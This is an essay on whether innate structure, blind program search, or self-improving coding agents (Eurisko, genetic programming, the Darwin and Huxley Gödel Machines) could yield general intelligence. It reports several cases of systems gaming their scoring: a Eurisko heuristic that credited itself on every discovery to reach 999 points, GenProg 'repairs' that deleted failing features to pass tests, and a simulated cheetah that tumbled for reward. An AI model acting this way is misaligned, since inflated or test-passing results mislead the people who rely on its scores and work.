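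The neurologist Steven Novella raised a different objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that a brain also gains information from experience. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. That is true of the finished brain, but Kurzweil's figure covers only what a child inherits. Myers made a related point in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), comparing a simulated brain to a perfect emulator of an Intel processor, which doesn't come with a copy of the game Halo: Reach. The comparison fits what people learn but not innate behaviour, such as a colt's, which is already present at birth.

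Neither man's argument shows how to find the description. There are about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 25-megabyte files, far too many to try them all. The human genome already contains the description, and anyone can download it. But biologists have had a nearly complete copy since 2003 and still can't read the design of the brain from it, so understanding the innate structure of a mind could take a century even if it fits on a compact disc.

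### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They gave each neuron in a large network a label of 0s and 1s representing the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A much smaller network, which plays the role of the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the connection strengths in the large network.

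They found a suitable small network by repeating three steps:

1. Train the large network on a task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those predictions and start again.

Each round favours weights that do the task well and follow a pattern simple enough for the small network to capture. The group ran 500 rounds for recognising handwritten digits. The table gives the large networks' accuracy on test images, first with the weights that the small network produced and then after ordinary training without compression. Guessing would give 10% on both tasks.

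| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy before further learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked on two video games. In one, BeamRider, a network still played almost perfectly from the start after 3,500-fold compression. The network for a simulated cheetah learning to run could be compressed much less, and the main experiment used only 4.9-fold compression.

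These ratios overstate how well the method works, because the original networks were far larger than they needed to be. A standard technique can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss. A simple classifier with no hidden neurons has 7,850 adjustable numbers and gets about 92% of digits right. The small network that scored 94% had 1,973, about a quarter as many, which is still a good result but a much smaller reduction than 322 times. In its press release, reprinted by SciTechDaily, the laboratory put the compression in the human brain at 400,000 times and said that technology couldn't match it yet.

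The networks started with more skill but didn't learn any faster. On the photographs, a compressed network's accuracy rose along the same curve as an ordinary network's, as if it had skipped the first part of the training. This surprised the researchers, and it is a problem for Zador's broader proposal that innate structure lets animals learn quickly.

Compression sometimes helped with a new task. Compressed weights for recognising photographs cut the time needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but took 92 times as many numbers. Compressed weights for handwritten digits, however, slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to slide on its back or tumble along on its head, which earned plenty of reward. The compressed version ran normally, and when the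 researchers made gravity 50% stronger, it adapted faster than the uncompressed one.

The experiment is not a realistic model of evolution. The small network learned directly from what the large one had learned, whereas a giraffe can't pass what it learns to its genes. The experiment also used gradient descent, which evolution lacks, and a separate small network for each layer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that specifies a range of strengths for each connection and picks one at random. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to a generative model, which produces new examples of a type with some variation each time. If they are right, the later version is closer to biology.

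*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to networks with memory. In one task, the network receives a stream of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the last n digits contain an odd or even number of 1s, for every n up to a limit N. In the other, it must determine whether the latest digit matches one from several steps back. Whenever the network reaches 98% accuracy and can move to a larger N, it grows by adding copies of a module of 20 to 80 neurons.

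The copies are identical inside, so the hard part is wiring each one to the next. With 80 neurons per module, a network that can handle 40 digits has about 240,000 weights between its modules. Hamidi and colleagues generated these weights from a small network that, going by its published dimensions, has roughly 3,000 parameters. The resulting network solved equally hard versions of the tasks, and the small network's parameter count hardly grew as N increased. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated wiring also withstood random damage better than wiring trained in the usual way.

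Both tasks suit a compact rule, because the network does much the same thing at every step. Some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values. The researchers also trained the connections to the output for each task, so their experiment shows that compact wiring rules can support learning but doesn't measure competence at birth.

In both studies, programmers chose the form of the wiring rules and training found their content. So even if Zador is right that a mind needs a great deal of innate structure, people may not have to specify it by hand. They would still need a way to find it for something much harder than digits. Shuvaev and colleagues trained their small network to copy a large one that had already been trained on the task, while Hamidi and colleagues adjusted theirs directly to reduce errors on the task. Both methods need a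 task on which a computer can measure success.

### One simple learning method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws a very different conclusion from the size of the genome. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each.

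Byrnes points out that human brains had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Humans can't have evolved a separate module for each. He therefore expects a general learning method to account for most of what makes people intelligent.

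People have long disagreed about whether the brain is a collection of evolved modules or one universal learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the second view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed how similar the cortex looks everywhere. Some experiments support this view. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes towards the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and its cells began to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do. Zador also accepts that the wiring of the visual and auditory areas is quite similar.

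Byrnes's claim is about the cortex, so a colt that walks an hour after birth doesn't refute it. Elsewhere he treats older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, as largely built from inherited instructions, and these parts also supply the drives that steer learning. He and Zador therefore disagree more about what an engineer has to copy than about animals.

Byrnes's estimates of what his method would need are much bolder. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, and in the essay he supports this only by pointing to his other work on what the brain computes. He also guesses that once the method had produced anything impressive, researchers would need 0 to 30 person-years to take it well beyond human ability.

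The size of the genome doesn't settle how much innate structure there is. It sets only an upper limit of 25 megabytes, which at 40 bytes a line is about 600,000 lines of code, and a program that long wouldn't be simple. The true learning method might take up a thousandth of that space or most of it. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and according to Byrnes none has produced a simulation with any modern practical use.

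One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes replies that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that this method exists. In the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader quoted AI researcher Beren Millidge's opposing view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

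### Text in place of inheritance

Others think that training on human writing already gives language models a substitute for inheritance. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has built in the ability. He called training on internet text "crappy evolution", a crude way of giving a machine a comparable starting point.

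Zador similarly suggested in 2019 that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training a network as "learning", since training has to do the work of both. On this view, a newborn colt should be compared with a network that has finished its main training, rather than an untrained one. Such a network can often learn a new task from a few examples. Marcus complained in 2018 that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules of a new game for itself, as a person can. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a trained language model now can, at least with a good harness around it.

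Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning, because the word would then cover everything that nativists and their opponents disagree about. But for someone building a mind, the label matters less than whether text can supply what the genome does. Writers constantly describe objects, intentions, numbers and places, so a model that predicts their sentences has many chances to learn Spelke's categories without a programmer defining them.

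This approach requires an enormous amount of data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models received about 270,000 times as many.

The gap depends on what counts as data. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain. Qwen3's training tokens, at about 2 bytes each, come to slightly less, 7 × 10¹³ bytes. But blind children learn to talk fluently without that visual information, so it can't be the main reason people need so few words.

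In the BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. The best entries have learned a lot of English grammar, although nobody built grammar into them. This counts against the linguist Noam Chomsky's strong claim that children could never learn a language without innate machinery specific to language. In 2024, the same models did only slightly better than chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as how objects and people behave. A young child knows much of this, whether from a genome or from years of handling things.

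Better training can close some of the gap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and as much computation as it could use. They trained larger models repeatedly on the same text, kept them from memorising it too closely, and combined the predictions of several models. At 200 million tokens, they estimated that the best combination would need about a fifth as much data as their standard method. If that improvement applied equally to Qwen3, a 270,000-fold gap would still be more than 50,000-fold. Zador has argued in lecture slides that animals are no better at learning than machines. If so, innate structure would have to account for most of the remaining gap. Byrnes would expect a better learning method to account for it, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

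Text is also a poor source for the skills Zador began with. In 2019 he wrote that nobody could build a machine that could make a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. In 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, but the video doesn't show how often the robot fails. People seldom write down how they move their fingers, so robot companies have to collect this information separately, often by paying people to do household jobs while cameras and sensors record their movements.

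## Whether blind search over programs can find intelligence

The four positions differ on three factual questions. The first is whether a machine can find the design that a general intelligence needs or people have to work it out themselves. The second is whether a system that improves itself keeps improving or soon stalls. The third is whether machines can build and maintain very large software, which a mind might need.

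Researchers have been trying to make machines find designs since the 1950s. The simplest method is to change a program at random, test the result, and keep the change if the program scores better. This requires no understanding of the code, so programmers have to supply only a way to generate changes and a way to score the results. If this worked for intelligence, researchers could build it without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought was far away.

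### The number of programs

Suppose a language has 32 instructions and the program we want is 100 instructions long. There are 32¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, candidates. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10³⁵. Many different programs can do the same job, but even if 10¹⁰⁰ of the candidates worked, a blind search would still take about 3 × 10⁵⁰ tests on average.

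Partial credit would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the evaluator reported how many of the 100 instructions were right, the searcher could settle them one at a time in at most 3,200 tests. If it gave credit only for each finished block of ten, each block would take up to 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, tests. The whole program would then take up to about 10¹⁶ tests, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

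In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues showed that rewarding simpler operations can help programs evolve a complex one. They used Avida, a simulated world of small programs that copy themselves with random errors. Programs that could perform logical operations got extra processing time and so left more copies. The hardest operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit, needs at least 19 instructions. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone.

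Ordinary code seldom earns partial credit. In a program that adds up a list of prices, a random change to the starting total, the test that ends the loop, or the place where the sum is stored will usually make the answer wrong for every list. Useful changes also often require several edits at once. To add a discount, the program has to store the rate, read it and multiply by it, and each step is useless without the other two. If a random edit has one chance in 10,000 of making each step correctly, getting all three at once takes about 10¹² tries.

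Software is less fragile than Lanier suggested, though. Eric Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs and reported in 2014 that over 30% of the changes left a program passing all its tests. Some of those changes probably did damage that the tests missed, and the rest left the program no better than before. Harmless changes can still help a search a little, because they can lead to versions of a program that are only one change away from an improvement.

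### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957, at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, the mathematician Richard Friedberg tried to get a computer to write its own machine code. In January 1958, The Harvard Crimson reported that he thought people would have to either turn work such as translation into an exact science or build a machine that could do things "without being told precisely how".

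Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, which had 64 instructions and 64 bits of data. A "Teacher" program ran Herman on an input and checked the output. A "Learner" program kept two alternative instructions for each of the 64 places and recorded how often each was in use when Herman succeeded. It favoured the instruction with the better record and occasionally replaced a poor one with a random one.

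Friedberg reported "limited success". Herman needed several hundred thousand attempts to find a working program, even for tasks as simple as copying one bit from one place to another. If one such task takes 300,000 attempts, finding a program that must do two of them before it earns any credit would take about 9 × 10¹⁰ attempts.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that Herman took about a thousand times longer than generating whole programs at random would have. The Learner judged each instruction separately, although an instruction is only good or bad in combination with the others. It also changed the program in small steps, most of which made no difference to the score, so it spent a long time trying programs that all failed equally.

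Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) described an improved version in *A Learning Machine*. They ran it with and without scoring individual instructions and concluded that scoring can help. They also found it useful to split a problem into parts. But by Minsky's account, the improved machine was still slightly slower than chance, and the improvements had helped mainly by making its search more random. I think he was right that the experiment didn't support learning by this method, though it doesn't rule out better ways of assigning credit.

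### AM and Eurisko

Before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat worked on programs that made their own discoveries. AM, which he finished in 1976, began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing which ideas to explore. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To invent a new concept, AM altered one of these programs. The test for a "set of sets", for instance, checks that a thing is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

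This search was only partly blind. The heuristics determined where AM looked, but AM altered the code without regard to what it meant. AM rediscovered the counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, but then its new concepts became steadily less interesting. Lenat thought it had run out of suitable heuristics, so he designed a successor, Eurisko, that could also create heuristics.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that the obvious approach, applying the heuristics that had worked so well on mathematics to each other, gave terrible results. Each heuristic consisted of two large pieces of Lisp, an "if" part and a "then" part, some more than a page long. Random edits to them nearly always produced rubbish. Over several years, Lenat divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, each with a known purpose, such as printing a result at the end. The average piece of code shrank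 from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics.

In one of Lenat's examples, Eurisko used heuristics to change another heuristic. It had a rule to try generalising anything that had worked many times, and it applied this rule to a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic then replaced "and" with "or" between the tests in H12's first condition. The new version met that condition much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After trying each rule and keeping records, it retained the one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

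Letting Eurisko change its own rules for making changes also produced some odd failures. One new heuristic quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't alter it, much as the designers of AERA later did. Another heuristic was a rule to delete every heuristic that Eurisko had made, and it was one of the first deleted.

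Lenat had also stored Eurisko's main control loop as data so that the program could rewrite it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". So although Eurisko could change some of its rules for changing rules, which is more than AERA's demonstration did, it couldn't improve the control loop that ran them.

#### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with around ten settings each, which allows about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, even before combining them into fleets.

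Lenat added the rules by hand and supplied a starting fleet. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and looked for differences between winners and losers. Its first changes were random. It then wrote design rules from the results, for example that more ships and heavier armour were better, and used them to guide later changes. Simulating the battles and revising the designs took 1,300 hours of computing.

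Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical exchange it lost 15 ships and sank 5, so its opponents ran out first. It also had a tiny ship that no enemy could hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and the winners couldn't destroy it. Eurisko won. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a quite different fleet.

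Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand, but that he had reviewed Eurisko's results after every 12 hours or so of running, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

Traveller was also an unusually suitable problem. The rules were exact, a simulated battle took less than half an hour, and few people had explored the possible designs. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, the first hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The hit left 100, which was still enough to keep the ship fighting normally. In mathematics, which people had explored for centuries, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and found 200 interesting concepts but no powerful new heuristics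 for the subject.

#### Why AM and Eurisko stalled

Lenat changed his mind about why AM ran into difficulties. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he wrote with Brown, attributes AM's early success to a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small random edit to one often produces another. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits stopped working. AM needed a new language in which its latest ideas would be short again. Eurisko could make small additions to its language, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat had done most of the redesign himself.

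This explanation fits the arithmetic of program search, because shorter descriptions mean fewer candidates, but it has not been tested thoroughly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for displaying interesting behaviour but a methodological failure, since nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to show why it worked and why it stopped. Haase, who was rebuilding Lenat's work at MIT, observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out". Lenat moved on to Cyc, partly because he had come to believe that a program has to know a great deal before it can learn much.

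### Genetic programming

Another Stanford computer scientist, John Koza, returned to random changes but used much more computing power and a better way of making them. His method, genetic programming, stores each program as a tree. In the tree for (a + b) × c, for example, the multiplication is at the top, with a branch for a + b and another for c.

The computer begins with thousands of random program trees, runs each on a set of test cases, and scores the results. It then breeds the better ones by swapping a branch of one tree for a branch of another. Because any branch can replace any other, the new programs always run, even if they do nothing useful. The scoring gives partial credit, so a program that gets 12 cases out of 20 right scores higher than one that gets 8.

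By 2003 Koza's group had counted 36 "human-competitive" results, meaning roughly that experts would have thought them worth publishing or patenting if a person had produced them. Of these, 21 reproduced the function of a patented invention, such as an electronic filter or amplifier, and two more were new enough to patent. One of the new designs was a controller, a device that adjusts a machine to keep it at a set speed or temperature. It did better than published controllers by standards set by experts in the field. In a 2010 review, Koza counted 76 human-competitive results, including work by other groups.

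These are real inventions, but they are small. Koza's circuits had dozens of components, and some took days on a cluster of 1,000 processors. Engineers had good simulators for circuits and controllers, and a circuit whose output is slightly wrong is often close to a correct one. General programming has neither advantage. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector tried a version of the method on 29 exercises from introductory programming courses, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. Their system made 100 runs at each exercise, testing up to 300,000 programs per run, and solved 22 of the 29 at least once.

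Making the programs longer hasn't helped much. Evolved programs tend to fill up with code that has no effect, which slows down every test. Yampolskiy adds that evolutionary methods usually find the easy improvements early and are unlikely to replace a program's basic algorithm with a fundamentally better one.

Blind search can sometimes repair large programs if the change needed is small. GenProg, developed by Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues, tries to fix bugs by deleting lines or copying in lines from elsewhere in the same program. In 2012 they reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in programs totalling about five million lines, at a cost of around $8 each. Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the repairs and judged only two of them correct. Most of the others amounted to removing the feature that had failed the test. Blind search can't distinguish a correct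 repair from one that merely passes the tests, so it needs much better tests than a programmer would.

### What evolution cost

Natural selection is the only blind search known to have produced general intelligence. It shows that such a search can succeed, so the next question is how much computing repeating it would take.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the cost by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Therefore

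10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to do all this in one year, depending on how detailed the neurons are. The lower figure appears to be an error, since their own figures give about 10³⁴ for the simplest neurons they consider. With that correction, the total over the year is about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

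Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a lower estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed the typical creature in our ancestry was something like a roundworm. About 10²¹ of them alive at once, each doing the equivalent of 10,000 operations per second, would perform roughly 10⁴¹ operations in a billion years. People who use her report call this figure the evolution anchor.

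| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Repeating evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Repeating evolution, 1,000 operations per neuron per second | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Repeating evolution, very detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

xAI's Grok 4 was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of when it came out, and the figure in the table is Epoch's estimate. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times larger. Even if developers have since done runs a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, the anchor is still 2 trillion times larger than those. Energy is an equally serious obstacle. Modern AI chips perform around 10¹² operations per joule, so the anchor's 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world now uses in more than a hundred million years.

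An engineer wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste, however. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have been lethal every time also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and saw no good way to choose between these numbers. Cutting Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude would leave the computation far out of reach, while cutting it by 15 would bring it down to the size of training runs that companies have already done. Cutting it by 25 would leave 10¹⁶ operations, which a phone could do in a few hours, so savings that large seem very unlikely.

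These totals also leave out the computation needed to simulate a world. Evolution tested its animals in the real one, but a programmer would have to build a substitute. A crude world might be enough, though nobody knows how crude it can be. It might even work better than a realistic one if its designers filled it with problems that reward reasoning.

### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates assume that evolution would probably produce intelligence again if repeated. Its success on Earth is weak evidence for this. Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. Only beings on those rare planets could consider the question, and all of them would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet. If Earth was that lucky, a reliable search would take 10⁴¹ operations multiplied by an enormous number of failed planets.

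Philosophers disagree about what to infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are many observers like us. There would be far more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption strongly supports the view that it does, almost regardless of what biologists find. Many people think this is a good reason to distrust the assumption. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers who exist. We then have to look for parts of the evolutionary record that luck in our own evolution can't explain.

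Animals that aren't our ancestors provide some evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain doesn't take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence of how hard it was to evolve neurons, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's.

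Timing provides a second clue. Suppose that intelligence required n very improbable steps in sequence, each likely to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete them all, the fraction that finish at least as early as Earth did is approximately

(time taken / total habitable time)ⁿ

Earth will probably be habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so the base is 0.8. With seven steps, 21% of the successful planets would succeed as early as Earth did. With fifty, about one in 70,000 would. So there were probably only a few such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

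The formula limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each was, and a single step could account for all the luck. But an engineer who starts with working artificial neurons can skip whatever was improbable about the origin of life, complex cells and nerves. I therefore think the enormous amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle to repeating evolution than the possibility that Earth was lucky.

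### Searching with some knowledge of where to look

A search needs far less computation when it learns from its failures. Lenat also used Eurisko to simulate evolving animals, which hardly improved when mutations were random. Eurisko then detected which changes had worked well together, such as being worse at fighting and better at sensing predators, and made them more likely to occur together. After that, the animals improved quickly. Gradient descent relies even less on guessing.

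Knowledge can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find the program of 100 instructions. A blind searcher has one chance in 32 of choosing each instruction correctly, so it faces 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ candidates. A searcher that could choose the right next instruction half the time, given the ones before it, would need about 10³⁰ attempts to get the whole program right. One that was right 95% of the time would need about 170.

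Yampolskiy makes the same distinction between two kinds of self-improving system. One kind, in which he includes the Gödel machine, searches by brute force and is too slow to be practical. The other has enough scientific knowledge to design and test its own replacement. He considers it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

Language models that write code can often predict the next piece of a program very well because they have learned from an enormous number of human-written programs. They search much better than Herman or Koza's trees on problems similar to the ones those programs solve. Their knowledge is a less certain guide to designing a general intelligence, since there is no finished example to learn from.

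## Whether language-model agents can keep improving their own code

A coding agent can edit itself because its scaffold is software. Its language model can predict that an editing tool that only overwrites whole files will cause trouble, and can write a better one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw weights. They argue that working in ordinary language leaves far fewer changes to consider.

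A seed program must find useful edits, and each edit must also help it find the next one. That second effect is harder to show.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pursued Schmidhuber's idea with tests in place of proofs. The system (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. The first agent combined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could only view or overwrite whole files.

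The tests came from two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from Python projects, such as bug reports, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot contains 225 exercises in six programming languages. One cycle works like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
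2. **Diagnose its failures.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it copes with those, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench go on to 200.
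5. **Store.** The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The formula for choosing a parent is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20%, so the system is about ten times as likely to choose the better agent. Once that agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weak agents always keep some chance of being chosen, which mattered because the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their own parents.

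After 80 cycles, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller rise on the full benchmark is to be expected, because the agent that does best on 50 tasks probably suits those tasks unusually well.

The agents made changes that a programmer would recognise as sensible. They learned to view part of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent, though companies had better private ones. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

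About half of DGM's new agents could still edit code, which is a high success rate for a program rewriting itself. But the agents didn't edit the program that keeps the archive and chooses parents, which stayed as people had written it. That program is the equivalent of Eurisko's main control loop, which Lenat never got Eurisko to change without introducing bugs.

### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

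Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. In that version, the starting agent wrote all the edits, so agents that became better programmers did not use that skill to produce their successors. SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from a fixed editor, an archive and a lot of testing.

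The other 11 points are evidence that better agents make better edits. The same comparison on Polyglot gives a gap of 10 points. Three full runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the simplified versions cost about $10,000 each on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have achieved with the same budget.

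The archive mattered more than self-editing. When the system always built on its latest working agent, one bad edit hindered every later agent, and the final SWE-bench score was only 23%.

Some of the improvements also helped other models. The evolved scaffold raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on 200 SWE-bench tasks from 19% to 59.5%, and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini doing the test tasks, helped Claude much less, raising its score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Many of that scaffold's edits may have made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

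### The flaws in SWE-bench

SWE-bench has turned out to be a poor measure of coding ability. OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark was no longer useful for this purpose. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

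Bad tests can't explain a rise from 20% to 50%, since the agents faced the same tests before and after. Such tests could still misdirect the search, because a parent that solved a problem correctly but failed its test would get a diagnosis of a weakness it didn't have. Better editing tools might also have helped a model write down any solutions it had memorised. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the gains on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because models were less likely to have trained on it.

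### Choosing parents by their descendants

A good programmer isn't necessarily good at improving its own code, and an agent with a high score can have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), from Schmidhuber's group, therefore judges a possible parent by its whole branch of the family. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. The system adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, which gives an average estimate of

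(1 + successes) / (2 + attempts)

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 80, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 52 of 80. DGM would favour A if both had the same number of working children. HGM uses the combined results of each agent and its descendants, which give an estimate of 0.42 for A's branch and 0.60 for B's, so it usually edits B. It draws a random number around each estimate before choosing, which gives branches with few attempts a better chance of further testing.

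In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues compared DGM and HGM using the same starting agent and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested the systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Both systems ran about 800 task tests. DGM raised the score from 60% to 86.7% and HGM to 88.3%, a difference of one task. HGM took 16 hours and DGM took 43, so the main benefit of judging agents by their descendants was speed.

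DGM cost about $45 to run in this comparison, against $22,000 for the original run in 2025. The newer experiment used a much cheaper model, a different benchmark and fewer tests, so the drop in cost isn't a like-for-like measure of progress. Still, a small research group can now afford to repeat such experiments several times.

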